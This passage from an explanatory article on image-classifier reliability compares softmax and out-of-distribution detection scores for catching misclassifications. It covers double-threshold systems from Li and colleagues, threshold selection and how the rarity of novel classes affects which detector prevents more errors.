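The maximum logit gets the better overall AUROC because it accepts more of the images from familiar classes that the classifier mislabels. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers would prefer the softmax. A team collecting examples of new classes might prefer the maximum logit, because more of the images it flagged would be new rather than familiar ones that the classifier had confused.

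Yang and colleagues also say that earlier comparisons, including Averly and Chao's *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) and the work of Guérin, Jaeger and others, all show that no modern OOD detector beats the softmax at finding errors. That seems slightly too strong, since Guérin and colleagues found that adding ReAct's clipping to the softmax helped. In Yang and colleagues' own results, ReAct did far worse than the plain energy score, perhaps because the constants they used, which ReAct's inventors had chosen on ImageNet, didn't suit all 13 networks.

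The low figures for the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also come from particular versions of these detectors on convolutional networks. Müller and Hein's length correction has since made the Mahalanobis distance much better at detecting OOD images, but this doesn't show whether it also improved error detection.

### Using two scores

If different scores work best for detecting errors on known classes and images from new classes, a system could use both. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's February 2026 comparison supports using separate scores. Scores based on the class probabilities, such as the softmax and GEN, were among the best at detecting errors on ordinary test images with both the convolutional network and the transformer, while the best scores for detecting OOD images were mostly different ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left the classifier's mistakes on ID images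 out of the OOD tests, so their results don't show how well any one score handles both kinds of error together.

*SIRC* (2022) merges two scores into one, so the user sets a single threshold. The first is a softmax score, either the maximum probability or the entropy. The second is computed from the features and can be their total size or their residual, as in ViM. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, SIRC gave modest gains with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The best version lowered AURC from 20.3% to 19.8% with near-OOD images and from 36.8% to 35.0% with far-OOD ones. With DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, every version did slightly worse than the plain softmax.

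Li and colleagues wrote that paper, but they are a different group from the Li and colleagues who reject OOD detection as misspecified. Their system keeps the OOD score and the softmax score separate, and accepts an image only if each score reaches its own threshold. The following invented example uses the pet classifier.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Softmax score | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
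| Clear dog | Right | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Unusual cat | Right | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Dark cat | Wrong ("dog") | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane | Wrong ("dog") | 0.95 | 0.2 |

Used alone, any softmax threshold low enough to accept the unusual cat also accepts the aeroplane, and any feature threshold low enough to accept the unusual cat also accepts the dark cat. Using both scores, with thresholds of 0.8 for the softmax and 0.5 for the features, accepts only the two right answers.

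To compare such systems, Li and colleagues extended two existing measures. *DS-F1* (DS stands for "double scoring") combines *precision*, the share of accepted images that the classifier gets right, with *recall*, the share of all ID images that are both accepted and right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach. In the example, the two thresholds give a precision of 100%. Recall is 2/3 because one of the three pets is misclassified, so DS-F1 is 80%. The best F1 with either score alone is 67%.

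*DS-AURC* extends the area under the risk–coverage curve to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs accept the same share of ID images, so at each level of coverage it takes the pair with the lowest error rate, and then it averages these rates.

Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse, because a user could always set the second threshold low enough to accept everything. So the finding that two scores consistently beat one follows partly from the definitions, and only the size of the gain is informative. The table gives DS-AURC as a percentage for near-OOD and far-OOD images. DINOv3 is a large transformer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet.

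| Scores used | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, DeiT-B | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 20.2 / 36.8 | 24.1 / 9.8 | 16.8 / 4.8 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 20.2 / 35.5 | 22.6 / 7.7 | 15.5 / 4.0 |
| Softmax and nearest neighbours | 19.7 / 33.5 | 22.9 / 7.9 | 15.7 / 4.8 |
| Softmax and ReAct | 20.0 / 33.1 | 23.9 / 9.3 | 14.6 / 3.9 |
| Softmax and GRAM | 20.1 / 31.3 | 24.1 / 9.7 | 16.4 / 4.8 |

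Li and colleagues conclude that a second score helps substantially with far-OOD images and only marginally with near-OOD ones. This fits the CIFAR-100 results well. It also fits the DeiT-B results in relative terms, since adding the Mahalanobis distance cuts the figure by 21% for far-OOD images and 6% for near-OOD ones. It fits the DINOv3 results less well, since adding ReAct cuts the figure by 18% for far-OOD images and 13% for near-OOD ones, and DS-F1 rises more on near-OOD images (by 1.4 points) than on far-OOD ones (by about 1.0). This may be because DINOv3 had already learned to distinguish many of the supposedly new objects during its large-scale pretraining.

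The best second score also changes with the network. GRAM helps most with far-OOD images on the ResNet-18 and adds almost nothing on the two transformers.

### Choosing the thresholds in advance

DS-F1 and DS-AURC use the test labels to pick the best thresholds, which a real system can't do. Li and colleagues therefore ran one test with thresholds chosen beforehand, using CIFAR-100 validation images and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The test itself used CIFAR-100 test images and handwritten digits.

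| Scores used | F1, thresholds chosen beforehand | F1, thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score still helps, but by only 1.1 points over ReAct alone. The system loses much more, 5.9 points, because its thresholds were tuned on a different kind of OOD image. The best softmax threshold for the pair was 0.37 on the test set but 0.93 on the validation images. A second threshold makes the system more flexible but adds another setting that can be wrong for new data.

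Better training can reduce errors more than adding a second score does. Li and colleagues' training method, *SURE+*, trains on blended and altered images, looks for flat minima and averages the network's weights over training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the softmax score alone, it lowered the near-OOD figure from 20.2% to 17.3%, whereas adding nearest neighbours to the ordinary network lowered it only to 19.7%. The two approaches can also be combined, and adding nearest neighbours to the SURE+ network cut the far-OOD figure from 31.4% to 25.3%.

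Higher accuracy doesn't always have this effect. *CutMix*, which trains on images made by pasting part of one photograph into another, raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-100 and improved the detection of handwritten digits. But it made the softmax much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With the softmax alone, the near-OOD figure rose from 20.2% to 25.8%, so a user who chose this network for its accuracy and OOD results would have accepted more errors.

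### When new classes are rare

New classes are probably much rarer in deployment than in benchmarks. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are novel, and a detector flags 5% of the ID images and 40% of the novel ones, the latter a realistic rate for near-OOD images. It would flag 495 of the 9,900 ID images and 40 of the 100 novel ones, so only 7% of its 535 flags would be for novel images.

The classifier may also be wrong about some of the other 495 flagged images, so those flags aren't necessarily false alarms. Suppose it gets 6% of ID images wrong, which is 594 errors. If the detector's flags are unrelated to these errors, about 30 of the 495 will be errors by chance. A score that drops when the classifier confuses two classes will catch more. If it catches a third of the 594 errors, 198 of the 495 flags are errors, and 238 of all 535 flags prevent a wrong answer.

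| System | Images flagged | Errors among them | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | – | 6.9% |
| Detector unrelated to ordinary errors | 535 | 70 | 6.6% |
| Detector that catches a third of ordinary errors | 535 | 238 | 4.8% |
| Perfect OOD detector | 100 | 100 | 6.0% |

The two imperfect detectors flag the same share of ID images and the same share of novel ones, so they would score the same on an OOD benchmark at this threshold. But the second prevents more than three times as many errors as the first. It also leaves a lower error rate than the perfect OOD detector, though it flags five times as many images.

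Better OOD detection is more useful when novel images are common. Suppose one detector catches 80% of novel images but its flags are unrelated to ordinary errors, while another catches 40% of novel images and a third of ordinary errors. Both flag 5% of ID images. If 1% of images are novel, the first detector prevents 110 errors per 10,000 images and the second prevents 238. If 10% are novel, the first prevents 827 and the second 580. They prevent equally many when about 4% of images are novel. That figure depends on the invented catch rates, but the best detector still depends on how often new classes appear, and a benchmark with a fixed mixture of images can't measure that effect.

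### Measuring errors in a working system

A team that already uses a classifier could find out directly whether its detector flags the right images:

1. Draw a random sample from everything the system receives, before any detector has rejected anything.
2. Ask people to label each image, and sort the images into right answers, confusions between known classes, and new classes.
3. Run several detectors on the sample, with thresholds chosen on earlier data so that each rejects the same share of images.
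4. Compare the error rates among the images that each detector accepts, and record which kinds of error it missed.

The sample must include images that the deployed detector accepted. A record of flagged images shows how many flags were justified, but not how many classifier errors the detector missed.

Measuring the error rate takes many labels because errors are uncommon. If the classifier is wrong on about 5% of accepted images, labelling 1,000 of them measures the rate to within roughly 1.4 percentage points. That is barely enough to tell the 4.8% in the example from the 6.6%, so a reliable comparison would need several thousand labels. If 1% of images are novel, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them, too few to measure how well a detector catches new classes. The team would have to label more images, or collect extra novel ones separately and weight them by how often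 they really occur.

Several such studies, in places like hospitals, factories and consumer apps, would show how common new classes are compared with ordinary mistakes. If the softmax score left fewer errors than the newer detectors in most of these studies, even at equal rejection rates, the benchmark gains in OOD detection would have done little to prevent wrong answers. A second score would justify its extra threshold in systems that receive many new classes if those systems did clearly better with it.
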